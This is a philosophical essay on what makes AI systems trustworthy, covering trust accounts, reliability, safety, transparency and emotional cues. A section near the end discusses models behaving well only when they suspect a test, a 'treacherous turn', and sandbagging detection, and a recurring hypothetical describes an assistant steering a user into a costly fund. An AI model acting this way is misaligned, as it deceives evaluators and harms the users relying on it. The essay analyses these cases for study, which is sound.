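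Ryan wrote only about "narrow" AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, because he thought more general systems were still speculative. Today's chatbots fit that description less well, since the same chatbot can write software, translate and give medical advice. But his main argument doesn't depend on the restriction to narrow AI, because a system does not acquire feelings or responsibilities just by doing more kinds of work.

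### Does the definition assume a human being?

On Jones's later view, a trustworthy person is competent and acts because someone is counting on her. If machines cannot act for that reason, no machine is trustworthy. One reply is that this argument assumes its conclusion. Jones requires more than competence because competent people sometimes let others down out of laziness or spite. A lift cannot be lazy or spiteful, so there is no reason to apply the extra condition to it. Without that condition, being trustworthy just means being reliably competent. This definition would let us compare taxi drivers and driverless taxis by the same standard.

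Reliable competence requires consistent performance as well as a high average. Suppose a steady system reads 80% of scans correctly at each of three hospitals, while an uneven one scores 97%, 95% and 63%. The uneven system has the higher average, 85%, but patients at the third hospital would be better off with the steady one. ALVINN, an early self-driving vehicle, had a similar weakness. It learned to follow a dirt road with a ditch on its right and drove well in that direction. When its engineers turned it round, it swerved from one edge of the road to the other, because it had learned to look for the ditch as well as the road, and the ditch was now on its left.

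The charge of circularity is partly justified, because Jones held that people can trust only things with wills, which excludes ordinary machines from the start. But *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) gives a separate reason to use trust between people as the standard, which is that trust protects vulnerable people only if the trusted party responds to it.

Defining trustworthiness as reliable competence also seems to leave something out. Daniel's savings assistant gives him excellent advice, but if he ever inherits a large sum, it will push him into an expensive fund even though it could still advise him well. Jones's condition guards against this in people. Someone who prefers the simpler definition can answer that the assistant is not reliable, because it would fail Daniel in a situation that has not yet arisen. That is a good answer, but "reliable" then has to cover what a system would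 do when its maker's interests conflict with its user's, which a record of past accuracy may not reveal.

### Obligations that come with a function

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) also want an account of trustworthiness that does not depend on a machine's psychology. They define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. A trustworthy babysitter, for example, is strongly disposed to watch and feed the children. They argue that an AI system has obligations too, because it has a function. Obligations of this kind do not require a promise. A heart ought to pump blood and is malfunctioning if it does not.

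An artefact can have what Simion and Kelp call a design function, which is the function its designer intended. It can also have an etiological function, which is what earlier artefacts of its kind did that explains why the kind still exists. Cutting is a knife's function in both senses, since its designer means it to cut and people keep making knives because earlier ones cut well.

A system's design function and its etiological function can conflict. Suppose a company designs a cancer detector to crash whenever it sees a common type of tumour. The detector fulfils its design function because it does what its designer intended. But hospitals have cancer detectors because they find tumours, so this one fails at its etiological function. Simion and Kelp hold that the etiological function overrides the design function, which makes the detector untrustworthy. They think an account based on Hawley's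 commitments would have trouble with this case if a machine's commitments came from its design.

On this account, the degree of a system's trustworthiness depends on how many of its relevant obligations it is disposed to meet and how strongly, and the context determines how much is enough. Simion and Kelp use this to explain the lists of virtues that companies and governments publish for trustworthy AI, such as safety, fairness and explainability. A credit-scoring system should explain its decisions, because people who are refused a mortgage need to know how to improve their chances. A cancer detector might not need to, since most patients would understand little of the explanation. But this overlooks the patient's doctor, who might understand the explanation and could use it to catch a mistake.

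Dong-yong Choi denies that having a function creates an obligation to fulfil it. In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) reply that a satellite navigation device still in its box breaks no obligation, because it only has to guide drivers when it is working normally in normal conditions. This reply narrows the supposed obligation but does not show that it is a real obligation. Saying that a heart ought to pump blood could mean only that a good heart does. Kelp and Simion's account could survive this objection, because a hospital choosing a cancer detector mainly needs to know what a good one does.

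Adam Carter uses YouTube's recommender system, whose function is to keep people watching, to raise a more serious problem. Suppose it does this perfectly, partly by recommending videos that promote conspiracy theories. If every kind of function counts, the system seems as trustworthy as it could be. If only the function of representing the world accurately counts, the account is right about cancer detectors but implies that no program for writing useful code is trustworthy.

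Kelp and Simion accept that the recommender could be perfectly trustworthy at keeping people watching. They compare it to a trustworthy gang member, who can be counted on to kill when his boss orders it. This would not make the recommender trustworthy at preventing conspiracy theories, which is not its function. They add that its effects on viewers are a reason to use it cautiously or change it, but have no bearing on how trustworthy it is.

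This is consistent, but it makes the account much less useful to viewers. The boss can trust the gang member, and YouTube can trust its recommender to hold an audience, but neither fact gives the victim or the viewer a reason to trust anyone. We need to ask what viewers are trusting the system to do, as Jacovi and colleagues do with their contracts. A viewer might trust the recommender to find accurate videos, but that may conflict with its function of holding an audience.

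The same problem could arise with savings advice. At present, Simion and Kelp can say that Daniel's assistant is untrustworthy because savings advisers exist to give good advice. But suppose that for decades companies kept making such assistants mainly because the assistants sold expensive funds. Selling funds would then help explain why the assistants still existed, and might become part of their etiological function. It would be strange if Daniel's assistant became more trustworthy because the whole industry had become as dishonest as its maker.

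On Rune Nyrup's view, an AI system has the obligations that should go with its role in a human practice such as medicine. A system that takes over part of a doctor's work would inherit some of the standards for that work, regardless of what sells best. Kelp and Simion object that machines have taken over human roles in factories, and that it is implausible that moral norms apply to those machines. But we expect a factory robot not to crush the people who work beside it, even though we would blame its owner if it did. Nyrup's view requires only this kind of expectation, and it explains why Daniel's assistant should serve Daniel. Applying the view requires us to decide what standards should govern a practice, however, and Nyrup admits that some practices serve unjust ends.

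Fei Song defends the good-will account by suggesting that people can trust a network of reliable machines and people with good will. Kelp and Simion reply that such a network can treat some groups unjustly even when every person in it means well and every machine works. They also say that an account of trustworthiness should allow for trustworthy AI now, because AI systems diagnose some cancers better than doctors do and patients will suffer if people don't trust those systems. The accuracy of the diagnoses is a reason to think a system trustworthy, but the harm to patients from distrusting it is not, just as the waiting list at Miriam's hospital was not.

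### Beyond accuracy

In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (2023), Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues think that comparing definitions of trust leads to a stalemate, and ask instead why anyone wants a notion of trustworthy AI. The European guidelines set out seven requirements, including privacy, human oversight and fairness. Accuracy is only part of one of them, technical robustness and safety. Zanotti and colleagues conclude that the notion is useful because it covers the ethical side of how people design and use AI systems.

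They therefore propose treating trust in AI as a separate notion from trust in people, though both require reliability and something more, and both matter when someone is vulnerable and cannot be sure what will happen. The additional requirement might be good will or a sense of obligation in people, while for AI it is features such as fairness and transparency. They think AI needs its own notion of trust, unlike lifts and thermostats, because AI systems act more independently, are harder to understand and increasingly make decisions that greatly affect people's lives.

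One example is software that detects skin cancer. Some of these programs match or beat doctors in tests but do worse on dark skin. This is unfair, and it is also an inaccuracy that an average can hide. If one patient in ten has dark skin, a program could be right for 97% of patients with light skin and only 77% of those with dark skin, and still be right for 95% of patients overall. A patient with dark skin who is deciding whether to trust the program needs to know the 77% figure.

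Their courtroom example is better evidence that accuracy is not enough. Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Suppose it were right far more often than any judge but could not give reasons for its estimates. A defendant could not contest the estimate that lengthened his sentence, which seems unjust even if the estimate was correct. Ryan could agree and still blame the court rather than the program. If AI's trustworthiness is a different property from a person's, as Zanotti and colleagues say, the rest of his dispute with them is largely about whether to call both properties "trustworthiness".

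It is also unclear whether anyone needs to understand how a system works to establish that it is reliable. Durán and Pozzi describe transparency, which is popular with philosophers and data scientists, and a less familiar rival called computational reliabilism, which judges an algorithm by factors such as how well people have tested it and how it has performed. In a similar disagreement between two other philosophers, Baron says that a sound record can be enough for people to trust a system that nobody can explain, and Fan says that it cannot. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, argues that Baron's case is stronger than Fan thinks. Medicine offers some support for Baron, since doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. But the drug stayed the same, whereas a company can change an AI system overnight.

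### Must an informant believe what it tells people?

According to the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, even an excellent record would not make an AI system trustworthy. In *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (2026), he accepts that systems such as chatbots are usually right, but argues that as sources of information they deserve neither the kind of trust we place in people nor the kind we place in objects such as cars.

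Pritchard says that to deserve the trust we give people, an informant must at least present what she believes to be true. A liar who accidentally says something true is still untrustworthy. Pritchard also uses Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution well because it is her job. Her pupils can and should rely on what she teaches. But Pritchard thinks a pupil who gave up his own creationism because of her lessons would feel betrayed if he found out that she had never believed what she taught.

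Pritchard argues that generative AI cannot meet this condition because it does not understand the language it produces and has only learned to imitate reasoning from huge amounts of human writing. On this view, a chatbot is more like a thermometer, which has no beliefs, than like a liar, who has beliefs and hides them.

The condition itself is open to doubt. Lackey used the teacher to argue that people can gain knowledge from a speaker who doesn't believe what she says. If Lackey is right, the pupils learned what they came to school to learn, and the one who feels betrayed was also trusting his teacher to be sincere. Someone who asks a chatbot about evolution may only want to learn about it, without trusting the chatbot to be sincere.

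Pritchard's claim about understanding relies heavily on how these systems learn. But children also learn to talk partly by imitation, so how a system learned is not enough to establish what it has learned. He also points out that changes to an image that are too small for people to see can make a system describe it completely wrongly. The 2019 study he cites predates the current chatbots, and it shows that a system processes images differently from people. That is some evidence against understanding, though people misread images in ways of their own.

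AI systems have since done things that are hard to describe as imitation. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859. He found it with Claude, the company's AI system, and guided the approach until near the end. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certifies that the proof is correct. Claude had no such proof to copy, so even if it was only imitating reasoning, the imitation served the same purpose.

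These proofs also don't show that AlphaProof believes what it proved. Some philosophers would say a system believes a claim if it uses the claim in later steps, defends it against objections and drops it when it finds a counterexample. Others think only a conscious being can believe anything. Pritchard mentions that a minority of researchers disagree with him about understanding, and he leaves open whether a later kind of AI could meet his condition. But he also says generative AI could never meet it, and his evidence can't establish that.

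Even if he is right, his conclusion applies only to trust in people. A railway departure board has no beliefs, but passengers can still sensibly trust it to show the right platform.

### The parachute that nearly fails

Pritchard's argument about trust in objects requires safety in a technical sense, where an outcome is safe if it could not easily have failed to occur. Someone watching television in a penthouse is safe from falling to her death, but someone hanging from the balcony by her hands is not, even if her grip holds.

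Pritchard gives the example of a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw, so that it nearly fails on every jump. It is reliable in the sense that it will probably open, but he says nobody should trust it, because it could easily fail on any jump. Skydivers carry a reserve parachute, he suggests, so that one fault could not easily kill them.

The example is persuasive partly because a 1% chance of death is terrible for a parachute, whatever the cause. To see what safety adds, we can compare two brands with the same odds. Every parachute of the fragile brand has a clasp that nearly jams on each jump and does jam on one jump in a hundred. In the mixed brand, 99 parachutes in a hundred could hardly fail, and the other one never opens. A skydiver who picks a new parachute at random has a 1% chance of dying with either brand. But if she keeps the same parachute for 100 jumps,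 her chance of surviving them all is 99% with the mixed brand and about 37% with the fragile one. She could also inspect a mixed-brand parachute to find out whether it was the bad one, whereas inspecting a fragile one would only show her that it had the same clasp as the others.

Safety therefore matters a lot to someone who will depend on a thing repeatedly or in changing conditions, but it doesn't always matter more than the odds of failure. If the fragile clasp jammed only once in ten million jumps, in any weather, a jumper would be sensible to choose it over a sturdier design that failed once in a thousand.

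Pritchard also argues that knowledge requires safety. Someone who concludes from the long odds that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but he says she doesn't know it, because a few balls could easily have fallen differently. She can know it by reading the result in a respected newspaper. Suppose the odds of winning are one in 45 million, and the newspaper misprints the numbers once in 100,000 draws. A reader is more likely to be wrong if she trusts the newspaper than if she goes by the odds. If Pritchard is right about these cases, knowledge cannot be just a matter of probability.

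Pritchard thinks generative AI is like the flawed parachute because it sometimes hallucinates, making up facts and even sources. When a user points out the mistake, the system usually admits it at once. He reasons that a liar would have stuck to the story and a confused expert would at least have been trying to get it right. He uses Johan Fredrikzon's term "epistemic indifference" to say that the system is not concerned with truth at all. It gives true answers by default but could easily give false ones.

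A system's readiness to back down is weak evidence that it doesn't care about the truth. A nervous witness may withdraw a true statement when a barrister frowns at her, although she cares about the truth. Safety depends on how easily a mistake could happen, whatever the motive. In the trial we imagined at Miriam's hospital, the AI system missed three tumours in a hundred and the radiologists missed eight. If three misses make the system unsafe, it is hard to see how the radiologists could be safe, even though they were trying to find every tumour.

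Safety can also vary from question to question. A good chatbot could hardly get the capital of France wrong, but it might easily invent a court case to support an unusual legal argument. We can partly test for safety by asking a question again, or changing it slightly, and checking whether the answer is still correct.

A test that asks each question only once can't show whether a chatbot is more like the fragile brand of parachute or the mixed one. Suppose two models each answer 97% of questions correctly when asked once. The first has a 3% chance of error every time it answers any question. The second is always right on 85% of the questions and right 80% of the time on the rest.

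If researchers ask every question ten times, the first model will answer about 74% of the questions correctly every time, and the second about 87%. Any of the first model's answers could be wrong, while most of the second model's are reliable, and a user could often find the unreliable ones by asking again.

Pritchard's verdict on generative AI as a whole is too sweeping, because he does not show that every chatbot answer is like one from the first model. But he is right that high average accuracy is not enough to make a source trustworthy on a particular question. The source also has to be one that would still have been right if the user had asked again or worded the question a little differently.

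He accepts that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they have independent support for what it tells them. For example, mathematicians could accept AlphaProof's proofs without trusting AlphaProof itself, because a computer checked every step. A patient who asks a chatbot how many tablets to take cannot check the answer so thoroughly, but she can compare it with the leaflet in the box.

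## Is outward behaviour enough to go on?

A patient can check a chatbot's advice about tablets against the leaflet in the box, but she can judge whether her doctor means well only by what the doctor says and does. Ruth was in the same position with Martin. Over thirty years, she saw him remember birthdays and spend hours beside her hospital bed. Most people would say she had every reason to trust him, even though she never observed his devotion itself.

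The best case for letting trust in machines rest on appearances starts from how people trust each other. Nobody can observe anyone else's motives, yet people are often justified in trusting each other, so outward behaviour must sometimes be enough to justify trust. If a machine behaved just as Martin did, it would seem unfair to demand proof of what goes on inside it, since Martin never had to supply any.

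### The same behaviour, the same treatment

Danaher, in *Welcoming Robots into the Moral Circle*, turns this thought into a theory he calls ethical behaviourism. He applies it to moral status, which concerns what we owe to other beings. Suppose we think we should be kind to a dog because it can feel pain, and we believe it can feel pain because it yelps and pulls away when hurt. If a robot consistently behaves the same way, Danaher says, we must either be kind to the robot too or find another basis for our belief about the dog.

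Danaher's theory is only about evidence. He accepts that pain may be what matters morally, and that there is more to pain than yelping, but he claims that behaviour is a sufficient ground for believing in the pain because we have nothing better. Even brain scans depend on behaviour, since neuroscientists learn which brain activity goes with pleasure by asking people in the scanner how they feel. Danaher therefore counts brain activity, and anything else an observer can record, as behaviour.

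In one of Danaher's examples, someone learns that their spouse of twenty years is an alien with a silicon-based body. The alien is as loving as ever, and Danaher thinks it would be remarkably cruel to stop treating the alien as someone who matters.

The theory allows for fakes. If a friend limps into your office complaining of a sore leg, and the next day you see him running up and down the street, you learn that he was faking by observing more of his behaviour, without looking into his mind. A pair of painted eyes is no reason to think that a robot can see, but you would have a reason if the robot could also describe your clothes and its gaze followed you around the room. Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, says we should judge such cues by how consistent and complete they are.

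He also thinks caution favours giving robots the benefit of the doubt, because it is worse to mistreat a being that matters than to be needlessly considerate to one that does not. This is reasonable for kindness, since a person loses nothing by saying "please" to a robot with no feelings. With trust, however, caution is a reason to withhold it, because someone who gives a robot control of her savings may lose them.

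Michael Hauskeller, writing about love between people and robots, objects that we can explain a robot's affectionate behaviour by its programming instead of by feelings. Danaher replies that evolution shaped people too, and that a genetically engineered baby would deserve as much consideration as any other. That is a good reason to think that a being with a designer could still have feelings, but it does not fully answer Hauskeller's point that the behaviour is weaker evidence of feelings if the programming would have produced it anyway. *Danaher's Ethical Behaviourism* (2020) argues that the strongest version of the theory relies on inference to the best explanation. On that version, we should believe that a robot is in pain if pain best explains its behaviour, and to judge that we need to know what else could explain it.

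### Signs and shows

Suppose half the waiters in a town are pleased to see their customers. Of those who are pleased, 90% say "Lovely to see you", and so do 20% of the others. A customer who hears it can be about 82% confident that the waiter means it. One restaurant starts to fine any waiter who doesn't say it, so all its waiters do. A customer there hears the same words in the same tone, but she can be only 50% confident, as she was before the waiter spoke.

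"Trust based on appearance" can therefore mean trust based on signs, which would probably be missing or different if the person or system were not trustworthy. It can also mean trust based on a show, which would look the same either way. The waiters' words were a sign in most of the town and a show in the restaurant with the fines, though no customer could have told the difference by listening. Anna's record of correct forecasts was a sign of a good system, while the calm voice that convinced George was a show, because it stayed the same when the system got worse.

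Sharkey and Sharkey (2021), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, argue that robots can deceive people even if nobody intends it, because a robot's looks and behaviour can make people overestimate it. For instance, a chatbot may pick up a warm manner from human writing, and its users may take the warmth for concern even though nobody planned this.

Danaher defends trust based on signs, and he requires those signs to be consistent, which helps to expose pretence because it is harder to keep up everywhere than in one place. He comes closest to defending mere appearance when he argues that we should treat philosophical zombies, imaginary beings that behave exactly like people but have no conscious experience, like anyone else. His reason is that nobody could have good enough evidence that someone was a zombie, and he does not say that experience is unimportant. His theory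 therefore allows that Helen was justified in trusting Paul and that Ruth still had something Helen lacked.

Danaher worries more about concealment. He discusses a robot that turns its eyes away from its owner while a hidden camera keeps recording. He calls this kind of deception a betrayal and recommends asking whose purposes a robot's signals serve.

Daniel's savings assistant is a similar case. Its years of good advice are a sign that it handles everyday questions well, but they are no sign of what it will do if he inherits a large sum. The same behaviour can be a sign of trustworthiness in one situation and only the appearance of it in another.

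### Trust that nobody decided to give

The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh gives appearances a larger role. In 2012 he criticised the usual view of trust, in which separate individuals assess each other and then decide whether to take the risk. He thinks people already live in relationships with others before they assess anyone, and that trust comes with these relationships. We do not fully control it, and sometimes we find ourselves trusting a person we have good reason to doubt.

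According to Coeckelbergh, we assume three things about people we might trust: they can use language to make promises and express expectations, they are free to let us down, and they already have some social relation to us. A robot may lack real language and freedom, but if it appears to have them, people can respond to it as though it were another person. He calls the result virtual trust. The robot needs to play its part in social life well. Since people also keep up appearances with one another, he thinks such appearances support trust rather than undermine it.

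Outward behaviour is often enough. A tired host who acts delighted to see his guests makes the evening better for everyone, and may cheer himself up too. But a surgeon who acts more confident than he is does not make the operation safer.

Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, later compared speaking machines and computer games to stage magic and asked whether the illusions they create are really deception. Audiences at a magic show enjoy the illusions without being fooled. They also don't rely on them for decisions outside the show, such as choosing a surgeon.

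Coeckelbergh defends trust based on appearance, but only up to a point. He still judges whether a robot is good at its job by whether it does what people expect of it. He leaves open when trust in robots is justified, and he recommends adjusting their appearance so that people do not expect too much. That advice makes sense only if a robot's appearance can be misleading. His account of how trust comes about is convincing, and it explains how Nadia could come to trust her companion app without deciding to, but it does not establish whether she should.

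### A good record or a good explanation?

People who want signs of trustworthiness have to decide what to look for in a system that nobody fully understands. A large AI model reaches an answer through billions of small calculations, and even its engineers usually cannot tell from them why it gave that answer.

In *Trust, Explainability and AI*, Baron (2025) argues that trust requires only a sound inductive basis, meaning good grounds for predicting a system's future performance from its past performance. Ning Fan, whom Robertson opposes, replied in *Explainability Is Necessary for AI's Trustworthiness* (2025) that opacity rules out trust.

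The disagreement depends partly on what trust is. The abstract for a University of Sydney talk, *Trust, Explainability and AI* (2025), which shares its title with Baron's paper, limits its argument to "some notions of trust". If trusting a system includes expecting good will from it, neither a record of correct answers nor an explanation of its calculations is enough. If trusting it just means counting on it to do a job well, we can ask which of the two is better evidence that it will.

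Supporters of transparency want a program's outputs to be explained, and Durán and Pozzi describe a tool that measures how much each piece of information influenced an output. In their example, a program classifies Mr X, a 23-year-old man from Vietnam, as having a low income, although he has made $14,000 in capital gains. Only 2.1% of people with gains above $10,000 have low incomes, so he might suspect that his nationality had counted against him. The tool shows that his marital status, relationship and education mattered most, which he could not have learned from the number of correct answers the program gives.

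But the tool is also a program and may be wrong or biased. We could check it with another tool, but then we would need a third to check the second, and so on. Durán and Pozzi call this a transparency regress. Anyone who stops and accepts a tool as reliable needs a reason other than transparency.

Computational reliabilism relies on that kind of reason from the start. As Ferrario and Loi explain it, the evidence that an opaque system is usually right comes from outside the system, and includes its technical robustness, how well it fits established scientific practice and what other scientists think of it. They suggest that a doctor could also compare a system's diagnoses with those she would have made without it. This works as long as she is a good judge of the cases. If she and the system disagree about a scan, she may need to order a biopsy to find out which is wrong.

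The regress weakens the case for transparency less than it seems to, because a similar problem affects records. Somebody has to decide which scans in a test really show tumours, and somebody else could ask how they know. In practice, people trust a thermometer more if it agrees with other thermometers, and they can come to trust a tool for explaining AI systems in the same way.

Baron is right that a sound record can justify trust without an explanation, but an explanation can sometimes show that a record is misleading. Suppose Miriam's system makes no mistakes on 300 scans chosen at random. Its error rate is probably below 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would get through 300 scans without a mistake only about 5% of the time. But this calculation assumes that future scans will be like the ones in the test. If Miriam learned that the system had been looking for a mark that her hospital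 prints on the scans of its sickest patients, she would know that its record was a poor guide to how it would do elsewhere.

Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations increase trust in an AI system only if they justify the belief that it is trustworthy and this belief leads people to monitor it less. They doubt that explanations do this for a doctor who uses the system. That seems plausible, since a doctor who reads an explanation of every result is still checking every result. But her patients trust the doctor and the system as a pair, and explanations might make the pair more reliable by helping her catch the system's mistakes. The patients can then trust the AI partly because they trust the doctor to check it. *Transparency and the Black Box Problem* (von Eschenbach, 2021) similarly concludes that we should try to make the whole social and technical setting of an AI system trustworthy,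 not just the system.

### Mistakes no doctor would make

A track record usually shows how many mistakes were made, but not what kind. Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, imagine an oncologist who gets 950 of 1,000 judgements right and an AI system that gets 990 right. The oncologist says a patient is eligible for chemotherapy, and the system says she is not. If only the number of mistakes mattered, we would have better reason to believe the system.

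Rathkopf and Heinrichs argue that trust should depend on more than how often a system is right. They borrow an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, in which a man called Roger is almost always right about which pictures show cubes but occasionally calls a cube something like a hippopotamus. Such a mistake would make people doubt whether his other answers had been as well founded as they seemed.

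They call mistakes like this strange errors. A strange error is an answer that strikes people as wildly wrong, caused by a feature of the input that they would not notice or would think irrelevant. In a famous case, researchers altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same to people, and a program labelled it a gibbon with 99% confidence. Ordinary, unaltered photographs can also cause strange errors.

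The chemotherapy case is a poor illustration because it has only two possible answers, and Rathkopf and Heinrichs say it is unclear whether an answer to a yes-or-no question can be wildly wrong. Their argument applies better to a system that has to choose between hundreds of neurological diseases. If the doctor's 50 mistakes each led to a week of the wrong tablets, while the system's ten each led to a needless brain operation, most patients would prefer the doctor. But wild mistakes can be easier to catch. Anyone would question a system that answered "hippopotamus", but a colleague could easily miss a confusion between two similar tumours.

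Strange errors also make a good record less informative. Roger's answer suggests that he was not recognising cubes in the way everyone had assumed, so his success with the old pictures is weaker evidence about how he will do with new ones. Rathkopf and Heinrichs consider a rule that would allow only systems whose mistakes are never too far from the truth. In their view, no finite number of tests could establish that a system would always obey the rule, and the rule might exclude an accurate system in favour of a less accurate one that makes more familiar mistakes.

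### Behaving well for the examiner

So far we have assumed that a system behaves the same way in tests as in use. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognise an official emissions test. The cars ran their pollution controls properly during the test and polluted far more in normal driving. They would have passed the official test no matter how many times regulators repeated it. Researchers discovered the problem by measuring the cars' exhaust on the road.

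The cars did not intend to deceive anyone. An AI system might also behave differently when it recognises a test because someone designed it to or because its training happened to reward this. It might also do so to protect an aim of its own, a possibility that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a "treacherous turn". Danaher mentions this as one purpose that a robot's misleading signals could serve.

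Suppose testers examine a new model before its release, and in 96% of cases the model considers that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which is a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend. The testers could not conclude from this figure that the suspicion changed the model's behaviour, or that the model would misbehave in use. A shop assistant may guess that a customer is an inspector and still serve him as she serves everyone else. They also could not conclude that the model can tell tests from real work without knowing how often it has the same suspicion in ordinary use. If the model were just as suspicious there, and behaved well whenever it suspected a test, it would behave well nearly all the time.

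But testers with such a result could not assume that the model believed their tests were real work. We would expect a model that suspects a test to behave well whether it always behaves well or does so only when it thinks someone is checking.

The model's behaviour in the other 4% of cases would be more informative, but there would be few of them. If it misbehaved in all of those cases, there would be a 98% chance of it misbehaving at least once in 100 independent tests. If it misbehaved in only one in fifty of those cases, the chance would fall to about 8%.

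More realistic tests would help, and so would observing systems in use, as the researchers did with the cars. In May 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which describes audits before release, monitoring during use and investigations after incidents as parts of overseeing AI systems. Monitoring can show how a system treats real users, but it may detect harm only after it has begun, and it would reveal nothing wrong with Daniel's assistant until he inherited.

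Interpretability research, which studies the calculations inside a model, could provide another kind of evidence. If researchers found the internal pattern that appears when a model treats a situation as a possible test, they could suppress it, run the test again and see whether the model behaved worse. They might also find a rule that no situation had yet triggered, like the one about Daniel's inheritance.

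Danaher could accept this evidence, since he counts brain activity as behaviour, but it goes well beyond the outward behaviour that users can see. Researchers may also misread an internal pattern, because they learn what it means largely by seeing what the model does when the pattern is present. Suppressing the pattern could disrupt something else too, so worse behaviour afterwards would not prove that the suspicion had been keeping the model in check.

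Researchers can test such methods on models that they have set up to hide something. In December 2025 AISI published the results of an "auditing game" that evaluated ten methods of detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A method that finds planted behaviour may still miss behaviour that a model has picked up in training, because the two may not look alike inside the model.

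## Why do people trust systems that only seem trustworthy?

Testers can run a model thousands of times and sometimes look inside it, but most users have only its replies, the company's name and what other people have told them. *Towards Warranted Trust* (Schlicker and Langer, 2021) presents a model of how people use cues like these to judge a system, adapted from psychologists' work on how people judge one another. We can't directly see that a new colleague is an extravert, but we may infer it because she is talkative and wears bright colours. Users have to infer a system's trustworthiness in the same way.

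### From cue to judgement

In *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025) extend the model, saying that the accuracy of a user's opinion depends on four things. Cues must be relevant, meaning that they tend to accompany actual trustworthiness, and they must be available to the user. The user must then detect and interpret them correctly.

Suppose Tessa takes an uncommon heart medicine and asks a chatbot whether a cold remedy is safe with it. She needs to know how often the chatbot is right about uncommon medicines, but she might go by its reassuring tone, which is irrelevant because a company can give that tone to any chatbot. The figure she needs might not exist because nobody has run the test, or it might be on a page she never opens. Or she might read that the chatbot answers 97% of medical questions correctly and assume that this applies to her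 question, when most of its mistakes are about uncommon medicines. She could end up equally overconfident in each case, but a more prominent link to the figure would help only if she had missed the page.

Some irrelevant cues strongly affect trust. Schlicker and colleagues give the example of human likeness, which tends to increase trust although designers can add it to a system of any quality. They also report that lay people seem to give more weight to a few experiences of their own than to large-scale testing. This is risky because a few good answers are weak evidence that a system is reliable. If a chatbot gets one question in ten wrong, about 59% of new users will see it answer their first five questions correctly. If it gets one in five wrong, about a third will.

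People also judge a system by what others think of it. One of Alemi's patients might have thought that the register and the hospital were two separate reasons to trust her, but both depended on the same forged papers. Similarly, a parent may treat a newspaper's recommendation of a homework chatbot and the local school's use of it as separate reasons to trust it, even if the school chose it after reading the newspaper.

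In this model, a system's actual trustworthiness depends on what each user requires. A system that is right 85% of the time may be good enough for a novice but not for an expert, who would do better alone. That is sensible, but Schlicker and colleagues add that users could increase a system's trustworthiness by lowering their standards. It seems more natural to say that the system is unchanged and its users now trust it to do less.

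*Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems* (2022) applies something like the swap test to individual cues. A good cue reflects a system's ability, how the system works or the intentions behind it, and people who rely on the cue trust the system less if that feature gets worse. The chatbot's reassuring tone is not a good cue by this standard.

### Kind words from a machine

People judge one another's competence and morality quickly and on very little evidence, and irrelevant features such as good looks can mislead them. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) says that people extend these habits to AI systems. In one study it describes, participants thought it natural to say "I trust the AI" but not "I trust the moon".

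The best-known early example is ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966. Its most famous version imitated a psychotherapist, mainly by turning users' statements into questions. If a user typed that she was unhappy, it might ask whether coming here would help her not to be unhappy. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on the program for months, but after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. People now use the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit a computer with understanding or feelings because its output resembles a person's.

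The secretary may only have wanted privacy, as people do when they write a diary, so her request does not prove that she thought ELIZA understood her. *Emotional Cues and Misplaced Trust in Artificial Agents* (Masotti) provides better evidence in its review of research on how people treat computers. People are overly polite when they give a computer feedback on its performance, even if they deny that computers have feelings. In a 2001 study by the sociologist Sherry Turkle and her colleagues, a robot's developer spent half an hour showing children how the robot tracked their eyes and copied their movements. Within minutes, the children were competing for its attention again. Adults may be less easily charmed than children, but the politeness findings suggest that knowing how a machine works does not always stop people from responding to it socially.

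Masotti argues that emotional displays are fair evidence of trustworthiness in people but misleading in machines. Suppose your car breaks down on a deserted road and two strangers offer to help, one with a warm smile and a worried voice, the other in a monotone. You would probably trust the first stranger more. Compassion usually comes with a wish to relieve someone's suffering, so a person who shows it is more likely to make an effort to help. Signs of guilt are similar evidence after someone has done wrong. If a friend who has gossiped about you apologises in a flat voice, you may doubt that she will stop.

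Some people fake these emotions, but Masotti points out that if most did, nobody would trust a kind face. An AI system can produce the same display without the motive. In his example, Alan tells a chatbot called FriendGPT about his troubles, and it replies that it hurts to hear how hard things have been for him and that it will be there when he needs it. Alan begins to trust it to support him. From a human friend, those words would normally be good evidence of future support, but FriendGPT would produce them whether or not it would help.

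Masotti also holds that most current AI systems are untrustworthy on every major account of trust. He gives the same reasons as Ryan and Pepijn Al, and adds that the systems do not share their users' values. This last reason is less convincing. He points out that companies build companion apps to maximise subscriptions, but a private doctor also wants to be paid and may still share her patients' concern for their health.

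His main argument doesn't depend on that claim, because he allows that FriendGPT might turn out to be reliable, though its kind words would still not be evidence of this. He also considers whether a developer could match a system's displays to its behaviour, so that it expressed concern only when it would act accordingly. He doubts this would work well in practice, partly because displays mean different things in different cultures and partly because the company could change the system or shut it down. But if a developer managed it, Alan would have some reason to rely on what FriendGPT told him. A machine's emotional display therefore need not always mislead, since whether it does depends on how the system comes to produce it.

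### Long and confident answers

An answer can also seem trustworthy because it is long or sounds sure. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed each of 301 people in the United States a language model's answers to 40 questions and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, are now old. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

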